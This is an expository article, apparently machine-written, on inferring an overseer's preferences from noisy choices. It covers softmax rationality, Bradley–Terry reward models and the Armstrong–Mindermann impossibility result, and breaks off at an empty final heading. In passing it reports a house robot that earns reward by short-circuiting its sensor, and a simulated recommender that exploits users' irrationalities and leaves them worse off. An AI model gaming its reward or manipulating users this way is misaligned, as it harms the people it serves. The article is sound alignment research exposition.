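# Identifying a Boundedly Rational Overseer's Objective from Queries: Quantal Response Models and the Armstrong–Mindermann Impossibility Result

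## The softmax model of a fallible overseer

Many methods for training AI systems infer a goal from somebody's choices instead of a written specification. The system offers options to an overseer, who may be a person or another AI system, and treats each answer as evidence of what the overseer wants. Overseers make mistakes, so the system has to infer both what the overseer values and how reliably the answers reflect those values. Psychologists and economists have modelled error-prone choice since the 1920s. From their work, AI researchers most often borrow the softmax choice rule, also known as quantal response or Boltzmann rationality, which describes reliability with a single number. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved that behaviour alone is not enough to separate preferences from errors.

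Suppose an AI research assistant drafts two reports on the same question, a thorough one that is slow to read and a short one that leaves out a caveat. The assistant asks its overseer which is better, and she picks the short one. She may value brevity, or she may value thoroughness but did not notice the missing caveat. Her answer fits both explanations, and the assistant will write quite different reports in the future depending on which it adopts.

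### The rule

A *query* is a set of options from which the overseer picks one. *Utility*, written U, is a number that stands for how much she wants an option. Under the softmax rule she picks option i with probability

P(i) = exp(λU(i)) / Σ exp(λU(j)),

where the sum runs over all the options in the query. The *rationality coefficient* λ sets how strongly her choices follow her utilities. (Other papers write β or η for it, or use the temperature τ = 1/λ.) Dividing one option's probability by another's and taking the logarithm gives the *log-odds*, which equal λ(U(i) − U(j)).

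Add a third report, long and padded, and give the three drafts utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The rule then yields these probabilities:

| Report | Utility | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 1.0 | 33.3% | 45.7% | 88.1% |
| Short | 0.8 | 33.3% | 37.4% | 11.9% |
| Padded | 0.0 | 33.3% | 16.8% | 0.004% |

At λ = 0 the overseer chooses uniformly at random whatever her utilities are, so her answers provide no evidence about them. At λ = 10 she almost never picks the padded report but still picks the short one about one time in eight. In the limit as λ goes to infinity, she is a perfect maximiser and always picks the thorough report. Her answers then reveal the order of her utilities but not the size of the gaps between them, so she would choose the same way whether the short report were worth 0.8 or 0.1.

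Between the extremes, the overseer makes mistakes that lose little value more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) treat this property as central to the approach in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*. It is a substantive assumption about people. An overseer who picks the best report nine times in ten and otherwise chooses at random would pick the padded report as often as the short one, and no value of λ reproduces that behavior.

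λ does not necessarily measure incompetence either. Feng, Ho and Tang (2023), in *Rationality-Robust Information Design*, point out that the noise may represent features of the chooser's utility that the modeller left out, or differences between individuals when the chooser comes from a population. A low λ might therefore mean that the overseer is careless, or that the overseer is careful but cares about something the assistant has no variable for.

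### Where the rule comes from

Softmax is convenient, which would be a poor reason to believe it. There are better ones, and they come from quite different directions.

The oldest of them is an axiom that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in the 1950s. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2021) states that the probability of choosing an option from a large set equals the probability of choosing a smaller set that contains it, times the probability of then choosing the option from that smaller set. This is equivalent to *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA: the odds between two options do not depend on which other options are available. At λ = 1 the overseer favours the thorough report over the short one by 1.22 to 1, and withdrawing the padded report does not change those odds. Luce proved that if the axiom holds and every option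 has some chance of being chosen over any other in a pairwise choice, then each option i has a number α(i) such that choice probabilities are proportional to exp(α(i)).

That is nearly softmax, but α need not be a multiple of utility, since any positive weight can be written as an exponential. Luce's simplest rule, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to its payoff, also satisfies the axiom. Goeree and colleagues explain that the probabilities under this rule change when a constant is added to every payoff. With payoffs of 1 and 2, the better option is chosen 67% of the time; with 10 added to both, it is chosen 52% of the time, although the difference between the payoffs is the same. Deriving softmax from IIA therefore requires another condition that rules this out. *The axiomatic foundation of logit* (Breitmoser, 2018) combines IIA with the requirement that adding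 a constant to every utility leaves relative choice probabilities unchanged, along with further invariance conditions such as indifference to how the options are labeled.

The softmax formula can also be derived from noise in the overseer's perception. Suppose she perceives each option's utility as U(i) + ε(i)/λ, where the ε are independent random errors, and picks whichever option looks best. If the errors follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic distribution, and her choice probabilities follow the softmax formula exactly. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) recounts a 1967 argument by Thompson and Singh for using the Gumbel distribution. The error in an impression is typically Gumbel if the impression is the strongest of many stimuli, but normal if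 it is the average of many small ones, which leads to a different model, Thurstone–Mosteller. It is hard to say which better describes somebody reading a report.

Softmax also falls out of an optimisation problem. Let the overseer choose her probabilities p to maximise

Σ p(i)U(i) + (1/λ)H(p),

where H(p) = −Σ p(i) log p(i) is the entropy, a measure of how spread out her choices are. Setting the derivative for each option to the same constant (because the probabilities must sum to one) gives log p(i) = λU(i) + constant, which is softmax again. For the three reports at λ = 1, always picking the thorough one scores 1.00, picking at random scores 1.70, and the softmax probabilities score 1.78, the maximum. One can read the bonus as a saving on effort: concentrating on the best option takes deliberation, and an overseer with a low λ finds deliberation expensive.

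The entropy bonus sits awkwardly with standard decision theory, though. Under expected utility, a random mixture of options is worth the weighted average of its parts and no more. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, tries to remove the conflict by separating chance, where the world imposes an outcome, from choice, where the agent selects one. His setting is a sequential decision problem, in which each action has a value Q that includes whatever follows from it. He makes four assumptions:

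- Preferences obey expected utility theory, but only over lotteries among fixed plans whose sole randomness comes from the environment.
- Preferences are consistent over time.
- IIA holds twice over. The odds between two actions depend only on the difference in their values, and the probability of an action depends only on how much value the menu would lose without it.
- Better actions are likelier, and improving an action never makes the menu worse.

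From these assumptions, with at least three actions and rewards that shrink with delay, Pitis proves that the agent must follow softmax, that its behaviour maximises value plus exactly the entropy bonus above, and that the value of a choice is (1/λ) log Σ exp(λQ). He also assumes that expected utility extends to the choices the agent will face later.

The part of the proof that yields softmax is short. The function ψ(d) gives the odds of choosing an action over one whose value is lower by d. If a exceeds b in value by d₁, and b exceeds c by d₂, the odds of a over b times the odds of b over c must equal the odds of a over c, so ψ(d₁)ψ(d₂) = ψ(d₁ + d₂). The only increasing functions with that property are exponentials, so ψ(d) = exp(λd) for some positive λ. Pitis acknowledges that this step is classical. He adds a derivation of the entropy bonus, which relies heavily on the menu-value half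 of IIA, an assumption he calls strong.

The theorem gives only limited support to softmax as a model of an overseer. Pitis offers his axioms as rules for how an agent *should* choose, whereas Luce was trying to describe how people do choose. The theorem also shows that some λ exists but does not determine its value.

Pitis also describes where IIA fails. If ten of eleven equally valuable responses paraphrase one another and the eleventh makes a different point, softmax gives the paraphrases a combined probability of 91% and the eleventh response 9%. A sensible overseer might well split her choices evenly between the two ideas, choosing each paraphrase 5% of the time and the eleventh response 50%. An assistant that fitted softmax to those choices would find log-odds of about 2.3 in favour of the eleventh response over any one paraphrase and conclude that she strongly prefers it, when she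 is indifferent. Pitis suggests an easy test, which is to check whether the log-odds between two options change when other options are added or removed. Economists usually fix the problem with the nested logit model, which groups similar options and applies softmax within each group.

Softmax is also used in game theory. *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) defines a quantal response equilibrium as a fixed point at which every player responds noisily to expected utilities that depend on the other players' noisy responses. With softmax noise, these equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the noise goes to zero, where Nash equilibria are those of perfect maximisers.

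### What answers can settle in principle

Even if the assistant's model of the overseer is correct, the assistant can still fail to learn what the overseer wants for two unrelated reasons, and more queries remove only one of them.

A quantity is *identified* if the exact probabilities of all observable answers determine it uniquely. *The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018), a survey of the concept in econometrics, describes identification as a question about what we could know given unlimited data of the kind we have. This question comes before estimation, because no method is guaranteed to converge on the true value if two different values of the quantity generate the same data.

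Having too few answers is a separate problem, and it can arise even when the utility gap is identified. Suppose the assistant knows that λ = 1 and needs to estimate only the utility gap between the thorough and the short report, which is 0.2. The overseer then picks the thorough report 55% of the time when offered those two. After 25 independent answers, the standard error on that percentage is about 10 points, so the assistant cannot tell which report she prefers. After 2,500 answers, it is about 1 point, and the standard error on the estimated gap is about 0.04.

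The overseer's answers cannot reveal the overall level of utility. Adding a constant c to every U(i) multiplies each exponential in the softmax formula by exp(λc), and this factor cancels between numerator and denominator. Utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0 therefore produce the same answer probabilities as 101, 100.8 and 100, or as −99, −99.2 and −100, at every λ and for any number of queries. Researchers fix the level by convention, for example by setting one option's utility to zero or by requiring all the scores to sum to zero, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) does.

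The convention doesn't affect the choice among the three reports, because that choice depends only on differences in value. It does matter if the assistant wants to know whether to write a report at all, because an overseer who finds all three worthless can answer the same way as one who is delighted with them. Adding "no report" to the options fixes this, since the overseer's answers then depend on how each report compares with having none. The same problem arises when queries fall into separate groups that share no option, because each group then has its own free constant.

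### The two-option case

With two options, the softmax formula reduces to P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ(U(i) − U(j)))). At λ = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ernst Zermelo devised in 1928 to rate chess players and which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952. The model is now standard in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of a language model's responses, a reward model learns scores that predict their choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* writes the model without the coefficient λ.

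Comparing only two options weakens the case for softmax. As Pitis notes, IIA imposes no constraint when there is no third alternative, and any increasing function of the utility difference will satisfy it. Deriving the exponential form from pairwise choices requires a condition that links the pairs. Hamilton and colleagues trace one such condition, that odds multiply, to the statistician I. J. Good. If the overseer prefers A to B by 2 to 1 and B to C by 3 to 1, she must then prefer A to C by 6 to 1, or 85.7% of the time. The Thurstone–Mosteller model, which assumes normal errors, predicts 86.5% from the same two facts. Telling these predictions apart would take a great many answers, and Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually fit very similarly in practice, so the choice between them matters little when preferences are moderate.

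The Bradley–Terry model has no λ because its scale is fixed. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) lists a logistic scale parameter of one among the assumptions that reduce a more general reward model to Bradley–Terry. For a single overseer, fixing the scale only sets the unit of utility, since doubling λ and halving every utility leaves all the probabilities unchanged. With many annotators, it can also be an empirical assumption. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) derives the model from annotators whose judgments are deterministic but personally biased, provided that the biases are independent Gumbel draws with a common scale. In that case λ measures how much annotators disagree with each other, and using one value for every query assumes that they disagree equally on all of them.

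## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from irrationality

The softmax rule fixes the form of the overseer's errors and leaves only their size open. A more cautious assistant might assume no form and try to infer both what she wants and how she errs from her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy* (2017) that this cannot work. They published a revised version at NeurIPS, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). Its title states their more surprising claim, that favouring simple explanations does not solve the problem either. They proved part of this claim and argued for the rest without proof.

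### Planners, rewards and policies

Their setting is a world with finitely many states and a fixed list of actions. The observer knows the world's dynamics, meaning the probability that a given action in one state leads to another. A *reward function* R gives each combination of state and action a number between −1 and 1. A *policy* π lists the action that a person takes in each state. Between the two stands the *planner* p, a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. Everything about how the person gets from wanting to doing belongs to the planner, including foresight, forgetfulness and bias. A perfectly rational planner returns the policy that earns the most reward over time. The softmax rule with a given λ is a planner too, if policies may be random. (Armstrong and Mindermann use deterministic policies to keep the analysis simple.)

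A planner p and a reward function R form a *compatible pair* if p(R) equals the policy the observer sees. The observer must find a good compatible pair and take the reward function from it.

Suppose the overseer chooses between a thorough report and a short one every morning and evening, which gives two states with two actions each. She picks the thorough report in the morning and the short one in the evening. A colleague would probably say that she prefers thorough reports at any hour but is worn out by evening. This explanation pairs a reward of 1 for thorough reports and 0 for short ones, in both states, with a planner that picks the report with the higher reward in the morning and the short one in the evening whatever the rewards are.

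By Theorem 1 of the published version, for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π for every input. Then p(R) = π, whatever R is.

This proof is trivial, as Armstrong and Mindermann say, but it shows that the overseer's policy is compatible with every reward function. Observing the policy can only rule out planners, since a planner that never returns "thorough in the morning, short in the evening" for any reward function cannot be hers. Any other planner remains possible, because it returns that policy for at least one reward function.

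An algorithm can infer preferences from flawed behaviour when it has only a few planners to consider. In 2015, Owain Evans and colleagues built one that observed simulated agents walking around a grid of vegetarian cafés, doughnut shops and noodle bars. Some agents gave in to a nearby doughnut shop against their own long-term plans, and the algorithm inferred both their tastes and their failings with decent accuracy. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that it had only six planners to choose from, none of them anti-rational, so its success is no surprise. Even then, some of its conclusions took the form "either the softmax noise is very high or the agent is naive about its own temptations". A noisy agent with strong tastes can look like a less noisy one that barely cares which restaurant it reaches.

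### Three absurd explanations that fit perfectly

A *degenerate pair* reproduces the behaviour exactly but gives an absurd explanation for it. The table lists Armstrong and Mindermann's three examples alongside the tired-overseer explanation and its negation. The negation reverses the sign of every reward and uses a planner that treats each reward function as the original planner would treat its negative.

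| Explanation | Morning reward (thorough, short) | Evening reward (thorough, short) | Planner | What she would want delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tired | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Highest reward in the morning, short report in the evening regardless | Thorough, thorough |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Ignores the reward and outputs what she did | Anything |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Highest immediate reward | Thorough, short |
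| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Lowest immediate reward | Short, thorough |
| Tired, negated | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Lowest reward in the morning, short report in the evening regardless | Short, short |

Under the indifferent explanation, the overseer wants nothing and simply acts this way. Under the greedy one, she wants to do exactly what she does, and the reward function assigns 1 to each action she takes. Under the anti-greedy one, she hates everything she does and always picks the worst option available. The explanations in all five rows predict the same choices.

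The last column shows why this matters for an assistant that would take over the choosing. With two states and two reports, there are four ways to choose, and each is optimal under one of the four explanations with non-zero rewards. Under the indifferent explanation, all four are equally good.

The greedy explanation doesn't look absurd in such a small example, since plenty of people do prefer a short report in the evening. It becomes absurd when the policy covers a whole life, because it then implies that the overseer wanted every typo, forgotten birthday and chess loss. Degenerate pairs also remain possible, in a weaker form, when the assistant knows that the planner is softmax.

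### How badly the assistant can do

The assistant's choice among the compatible reward functions matters because they can recommend very different actions. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the harm from a wrong choice by *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns than the best available policy. They show that every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible for any policy.

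The proof pairs each reward function with its negative. Take the reward function R with the largest gap between M, the expected total under the best policy, and m, the expected total under the worst. The largest possible regret is then M − m. Suppose the assistant follows any policy and earns an expected total of V under R. Under −R it earns −V, and the best achievable total is −m. Its regret is therefore M − V if R is true and V − m if −R is true. These add up to M − m, so at least one of them is at least half of M − m. By Theorem 1, both R and −R are compatible with whatever the overseer did, so observing her cannot rule out a regret this large.

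Suppose that, in one day of reports, each right choice is worth 1 and each wrong one −1. Then M = 2, m = −2 and the largest possible regret is 4. If the assistant follows a fixed rule, such as copying her, some reward function makes it wrong both times, and its regret is 4. If it flips a coin each time, its expected regret is at most 2. No amount of observation improves that guarantee. But the guarantee is for the worst case over all reward functions, and an assistant with sensible expectations about people might do far better with an actual overseer. The theorem leaves open where those expectations would come from.

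Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) had already proved this bound in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, for a learner whose observed reward signal may be false. Each world in their analysis has a mirror world where the true reward is one minus the original and the corruption undoes the flip, so the learner sees the same signals in both. Whatever the learner does, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to a constant. Their example is a house robot that finds it gets maximum reward by standing in the shower, which short-circuits its sensor. The shower reward may be false, but the robot cannot rule out that the reward for baking cakes is the false one and that it should be standing in the shower. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the planner takes the role of the corruption. A NeurIPS reviewer of their 2018 paper made the same point in a published report, and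 advised them to put less weight on this theorem and more on their argument about simplicity.

Everitt and colleagues got positive results only by assuming that the designers can guarantee that certain states are free of corruption and that the number of corrupt states among the rest is limited. Inferring an overseer's preferences requires a comparable assumption.

### Why more observation does not help

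Watching the overseer for longer, or in more varied situations, would not separate her preferences from her irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows her complete policy, including what she would do in states she never reaches, so the observer would learn nothing new from watching her further.

Other ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning, the field that infers rewards from behaviour, are milder. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that if the observer knows the planner is softmax over long-run value, unlimited data determine the reward up to a "shaping" term, which adds reward for being in a state and removes it, on average, when the agent moves to the next. Observing the agent in a second environment can reduce this ambiguity. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 proof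 that two environments with sufficiently different dynamics are enough to identify the same agent's rewards up to a constant.

If the planner is unknown, observing the overseer in a second environment does not help separate her preferences from her irrationality. We can treat the two environments as one larger environment, and Theorem 1 then applies to the combined policy. Asking her fails for the same reason. If the assistant asks whether she is tired and she says "yes", her answer is just another action in another state. On the greedy explanation, she wanted to say "yes" at that moment. To treat her answer as a truthful report of her state of mind, the assistant must already assume something about how her words relate to her wants.

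### Does simplicity help?

A preference for simpler theories usually gets around theorems of this type. The original No Free Lunch theorems state that all learning algorithms do equally badly when averaged over all possible data sets. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) dismisses that premise as absurd for real-world situations, because the world has structure that a learner can exploit by preferring the simplest theory consistent with its data. The planner in the proof of Theorem 1 looks like something Occam's razor should also rule out, because it seems to consist of a giant table listing everything the overseer ever does.

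Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs an object. The overseer's policy needs no giant table under this measure. Whatever regularities her behaviour has, the shortest program for it will use them. Given that program, the degenerate pairs take hardly any extra code:

- For the indifferent pair, the planner runs the policy program and ignores its reward input, and the reward program always returns 0.
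- For the greedy pair, the reward program runs the policy program and returns 1 if the action matches its output and 0 otherwise. The planner picks the action with the highest reward.
- The anti-greedy pair uses the same code with a minus sign in the reward and "lowest" in place of "highest".

The published version makes "hardly any" precise by considering *c-reasonable* languages, in which a few basic operations can each be written in at most c bits. These operations include turning a policy into a degenerate pair, applying a planner to a reward, and flipping the signs of both.

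Proposition 7 states that the degenerate pairs are almost as simple as the simplest compatible pair. Suppose, for example, that the shortest program for the policy has 1,000,000 bits and that c is 100. Each degenerate pair then needs at most 1,000,100 bits. Every compatible pair needs at least 999,900 bits, because adding at most 100 bits to apply its planner to its reward produces the policy, which has no program shorter than 1,000,000 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore within 200 bits of the minimum.

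By Proposition 8, negating both the planner and the reward adds at most c bits of complexity, so a sensible pair and its negation are about equally simple. Even if simplicity somehow rules out all three degenerate pairs, it therefore can't reliably separate these two. For example, someone who likes thorough reports and pursues them imperfectly is about as simple to describe as someone who dislikes them and plans in exactly the inverted way. If the assistant gives the two equal weight, every policy has an expected reward of zero, so it has no reason to prefer one policy over another.

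Neither proposition establishes where the sensible pair falls in the ranking. It might need 999,950 bits and be simpler than all three degenerate pairs, or need 1,300,000 and be much more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it is more complex. In Conjecture 9 of the published version, they propose that a reasonable planner and reward for a human being will not be close to the simplest compatible pair.

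The preprint had gone further and included a theorem. It uses a function B that records, for each state, how much immediate reward the person gives up by not taking the best action. In the reports example, B under the tired explanation is 0 in the morning and −1 in the evening. It is 0 at both times under the greedy and indifferent explanations, and −1 at both times under the anti-greedy one. For a whole human life, B is a very long record of mistakes and sacrifices under a sensible explanation, but a constant under a degenerate one. If recording the sensible explanation's B takes many more bits than recording the policy, any pair from which that B can be computed must be longer than the degenerate pairs.

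The argument depends entirely on that "if". The same NeurIPS reviewer called it a strong assumption without justification, and noted that the constant in the inequality could be large and that its coefficient looked chosen to make the proof work. The reviewer found the authors' reply convincing and raised the paper's score, but the published version presents the claim as a conjecture. The preprint says that a simple way to get from the policy to B would undermine the result.

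### Objections to the simplicity argument

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language, and one could design a language with a single symbol for "values thoroughness, tires by evening". Armstrong and Mindermann grant that the sensible pair would be exceptionally simple in such a language. But its designer would need to know the correct pair beforehand. Even then, the degenerate pairs would not be much more complex, because a language that makes the sensible pair simple also makes the policy simple, and the degenerate pairs are built from the policy.

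Under the usual simplicity prior, each additional bit of complexity halves an explanation's probability, so an explanation that is 200 bits simpler than another is about 10⁶⁰ times more probable. Two explanations can therefore be "not far" apart in the sense of Proposition 7 even when one is almost certain to be right relative to the other, and either could be the favoured one.

Another suggestion, penalising slow programs as well as long ones, doesn't help, as an appendix to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper shows. The indifferent pair already runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy planner is slower because it runs the entire policy program once for every action it considers. But if planners may inspect the reward function's source code, it can recognise the "return 1 if the action matches" wrapper, strip it off and run the program inside once. Limiting only the reward's complexity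 fails because the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward, and limiting only the planner's complexity fails because the greedy planner is tiny. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex, as some people have proposed, excludes the three standard cases but allows hybrids, such as an overseer who is indifferent in the mornings and greedy in the evenings.

A better objection targets Conjecture 9. Every degenerate pair contains the shortest program for the policy, and that program may work by describing what the overseer wants, describing how she tires and gets distracted, and applying one to the other. If so, each degenerate pair contains the sensible pair plus extra code, and a search for the shortest explanation finds the sensible pair first. The complexity of human wants and biases doesn't answer this objection, because human behaviour is complex too and only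 the difference in complexity between them matters.

The second part of the same objection is that the argument seems to count against physics as well as psychology. Physicists explain the history of the world by laws acting on initial conditions. A degenerate alternative has no initial conditions and a single law, "this history happens", and it needs only slightly more code than the shortest program for the history. If near-minimal alternatives like this were enough to discredit Occam's razor, physicists could not use it either.

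*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a forum post that follows up the paper, compares general relativity with a rival theory that makes identical predictions. No data can shift the relative probability of the two, but this doesn't matter because either theory can be used to make predictions. With preferences, the choice does matter. The greedy and anti-greedy explanations also make identical predictions, but an assistant will deliver opposite reports depending on which one it believes.

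Physicists want to predict what will happen, but also to know what would have happened if, for example, a dam had failed. A defender of the razor can point out that "this history happens" does not answer this, because it gives the same history whatever one changes. This defence does not extend to separating preferences from irrationality. Armstrong and Mindermann's observer already knows what the agent would do in every state, including those that never arise, because the policy covers them all. Dividing the policy into wants and errors is a further step, and the competing divisions predict the same result in every experiment.

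This leaves Conjecture 9 unproven, and the objection that the arguments for it are weak seems right. Nobody has shown that the simplest explanation of a person is absurd. There is some reason to doubt that it is the sensible one, because a brain may not have separate parts for wanting and planning. The shortest program for a person might have dozens of interacting parts, and sorting them into preferences and errors would then require a judgement about what counts as an error. Theorem 1 and Proposition 8 hold whether or not the conjecture is true. Even if the sensible pair is the simplest, its negation is at most c bits more complex.

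### What people add when they read each other

People often correctly infer what others want. The overseer's colleague can tell what she wants from one look at her on a Thursday evening. If the theorem implied that such inferences were impossible, that would count against the theorem.

It implies only that the colleague is using something besides behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, meaning one that lets an observer distinguish two planner–reward pairs that produce the same policy. Since the pairs yield the same observations, the assumption cannot come from observation. Their example is a contestant in a spelling bee who gets a word wrong, curses, says "I'm such an idiot", blushes and stares at the floor. The behaviour alone reveals nothing about what the contestant wanted. It becomes informative once the observer assumes that shame and regret mark a failure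 to get what one wanted. People make that assumption without noticing, and it feels like seeing a fact because they mostly agree about which behaviour is irrational.

An assistant that took the assumption too literally might try to minimise expressions of shame, which it could do by preventing people from attempting difficult words.

Evidence about how a person reasons can help in a way that behaviour alone cannot. In a poker hand that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, Alice holds a full house, and Bob, who has been playing very confidently, can beat her only with four tens. Alice calls. She may want money and judge from the odds that she will win, or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. These two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and her call fits both. An observer could tell which is right by reading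 her decision procedure and finding that it computes the odds from the cards and calls when they favour her. But the observer would need to know that the variable labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, and the variables in a human brain have no labels.

Economists had found a related problem a decade earlier. *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2007) argued that even unlimited choice data from a perfectly rational person cannot reveal what makes her better off. Its extreme example is a woman who would be happiest if a painful early death were her only option, but who prefers cake whenever she has a choice. She always picks cake, as does someone who simply likes cake. Offering her a choice between menus does not help, because that is still a choice. The problem arises from preferences that depend on the available options, and it requires no irrationality.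 *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) called it the impossibility of "Skinnerian" welfare economics, after the behaviourist B. F. Skinner.

Kőszegi and Rabin were more optimistic than Armstrong and Mindermann about the remedy. Suppose a woman has just seen a fair coin land heads three times. She turns down a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails, and takes one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails, which is worth $2.50 less on average. After three tails, she makes the same choice with heads and tails swapped. If the observer assumes that her liking for money does not depend on coin flips, he can infer that she thinks the other side is "due", which is the gambler's fallacy. He can then use that mistake to learn her tastes. If after three heads she would rather get oranges on tails and apples on heads than the reverse, she likes oranges more. Kőszegi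 and Rabin describe such preferences as revealed by behaviour but not implemented by it.

Köszegi and Rabin also call the gambler's fallacy a more parsimonious explanation than an unexplained fondness for betting on tails after heads. But they compare only explanations that already include beliefs, tastes and a steady liking for money, so their argument does not rest on simplicity alone. The assumption about money is a very modest normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, which suggests that a little outside information can help a lot in separating preferences from irrationality.

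### How much is missing

Armstrong later restated the theorem in terms of information. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, write it as

H(R, p) > H(π),

where H is entropy, this time a measure of the assistant's uncertainty in bits. There is more to find out about preferences and biases together than about behaviour, so knowing the behaviour completely still leaves something unknown. If the assistant starts out regarding the five explanations in the table as equally likely, then log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits, remain missing after it has learned the overseer's policy, and watching her supplies none of them.

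This states Theorem 1 clearly but does not establish Conjecture 9, although it can seem to. The inequality holds because many pairs lead to the same policy, and it does not show whether the sensible pair has a long or a short description.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that learning human values must be at least "semi-supervised", with normative assumptions serving as the labelled examples. Programmers already supply some of these labels without realising it when they correct an "obvious" error or tag data with an "obvious" but value-laden category. How many labels are needed is an open question. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic scenario, in which a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough for an algorithm to learn the distinction, and a pessimistic one, in which they are not.

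One could also learn the planner first, for instance from tasks where the reward is known, and then work back to the preferences. Gorman and Armstrong think this order is dangerous. They simulated a recommender system that each day picks one of 1,000 videos and tries to get the user to watch it to the end. Five features of each video appeal to the user's preferences and five exploit irrationalities, such as a weakness for cliffhangers. The further either set of features is from the user's profile, the less likely the user is to finish the video.

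A system given both users' preferences and their irrationalities got them to finish 77% of its videos, but left them on average 2.4 units of reward worse off than if they had done something else. A system that chose what users would most enjoy got them to finish only 46%, but left them about 3 units better off. Two other systems started with only the preferences or only the irrationalities, and were equally good at getting videos watched. The one given the irrationalities did the most harm at the start, before it had learned anything about what users liked. The one given the preferences made better choices at first and became more harmful as it learned users' irrationalities. The effect depends on the system's goal, which was to get videos watched rather than to please users. An assistant that is still learning its overseer's objective is in a similar position, because it does not yet have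 the right goal either.

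## What softmax choices reveal and what they leave open

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem places no restriction on the planner. If the assistant assumes that the planner is softmax, with the same λ for every query, it can rule out most of the absurd explanations. It can also learn how large the overseer's preferences are relative to one another, but not their absolute size. A perfect maximiser's choices among the same options would not show even the relative sizes.

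### Ratios of utility differences

Suppose the overseer compares three new drafts, A, B and C, two at a time. She picks A over B 73% of the time and B over C 88% of the time, so the log-odds are 1 and 2. Log-odds equal λ times the utility difference, so U(A) − U(B) = 1/λ and U(B) − U(C) = 2/λ. The assistant does not know λ, but it can tell that the second gap is twice the first because λ cancels from the ratio. The model also predicts that she will pick A over C 95% of the time (log-odds of 3), which the assistant can check.

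The ratio matters when the assistant's options involve risk. Suppose it can either deliver B for certain or try a method that produces A half the time and C half the time. Setting C to 0 and the smaller gap to 1 gives A, B and C utilities of 3, 2 and 0. The gamble is then worth 1.5, so B is better. A perfect maximiser would always pick A over B and B over C. Those choices fit utilities of 3, 2 and 0, but they also fit 3, 1 and 0, which would make the gamble better.

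*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that noisy softmax comparisons narrow down the reward more than error-free ones do. An overseer who chooses by softmax makes more mistakes when the options are closer in utility, so the frequency of her mistakes shows how far apart they are. If her error rate doesn't depend on that gap, as when she answers at random one time in ten, her choices reveal only the order of her utilities.

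A perfect maximiser can reveal the ratios of her utility gaps too, if the assistant offers her gambles. If her utilities for A, B and C are 3, 2 and 0, she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability 2/3 and C otherwise. Once the assistant finds that probability, it can calculate the ratio of the gaps.

However, the ratios depend on the shape of the noise. If the overseer's errors are normal, as in the Thurstone–Mosteller model, choice rates of 73% and 88% imply gaps in the ratio 1 to 1.9, which is close enough to 1 to 2 for most purposes. But if she picked B over C 99.9% of the time instead of 88%, the ratio would be 1 to 6.9 under softmax and 1 to 5.0 under normal errors. Inferences from choices that are nearly always the same are therefore less reliable.

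### The scale ambiguity

The assistant still does not know whether the overseer cares a great deal about the difference between A and B or hardly at all. A choice rate of 73% means that λ(U(A) − U(B)) = 1, which is true for a utility difference of 1 with λ = 1, a difference of 0.1 with λ = 10, or a difference of 10 with λ = 0.1.

No set of queries can separate (U, λ) from (kU, λ/k) for any positive number k, however long the menus or however many answers we collect. If we multiply every utility by k and divide λ by k, the exponent for option i is still (λ/k) × kU(i) = λU(i), so every choice probability stays the same. With n options, there are n utilities and one λ to find, but the answers fix only n − 1 independent numbers, the differences in λU. The two missing numbers are the overall level of utility and its scale.

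Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, describe the two ends of this range as a highly rational agent playing for low stakes and a highly irrational one playing for high stakes, and the two may behave identically. Researchers often choose one pair of rationality and stakes by convention, for example by requiring the reward weights to sum to one, as *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) does. Such a convention makes the answer unique but adds no information about how much the overseer cares.

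### Absurd explanations that softmax still allows

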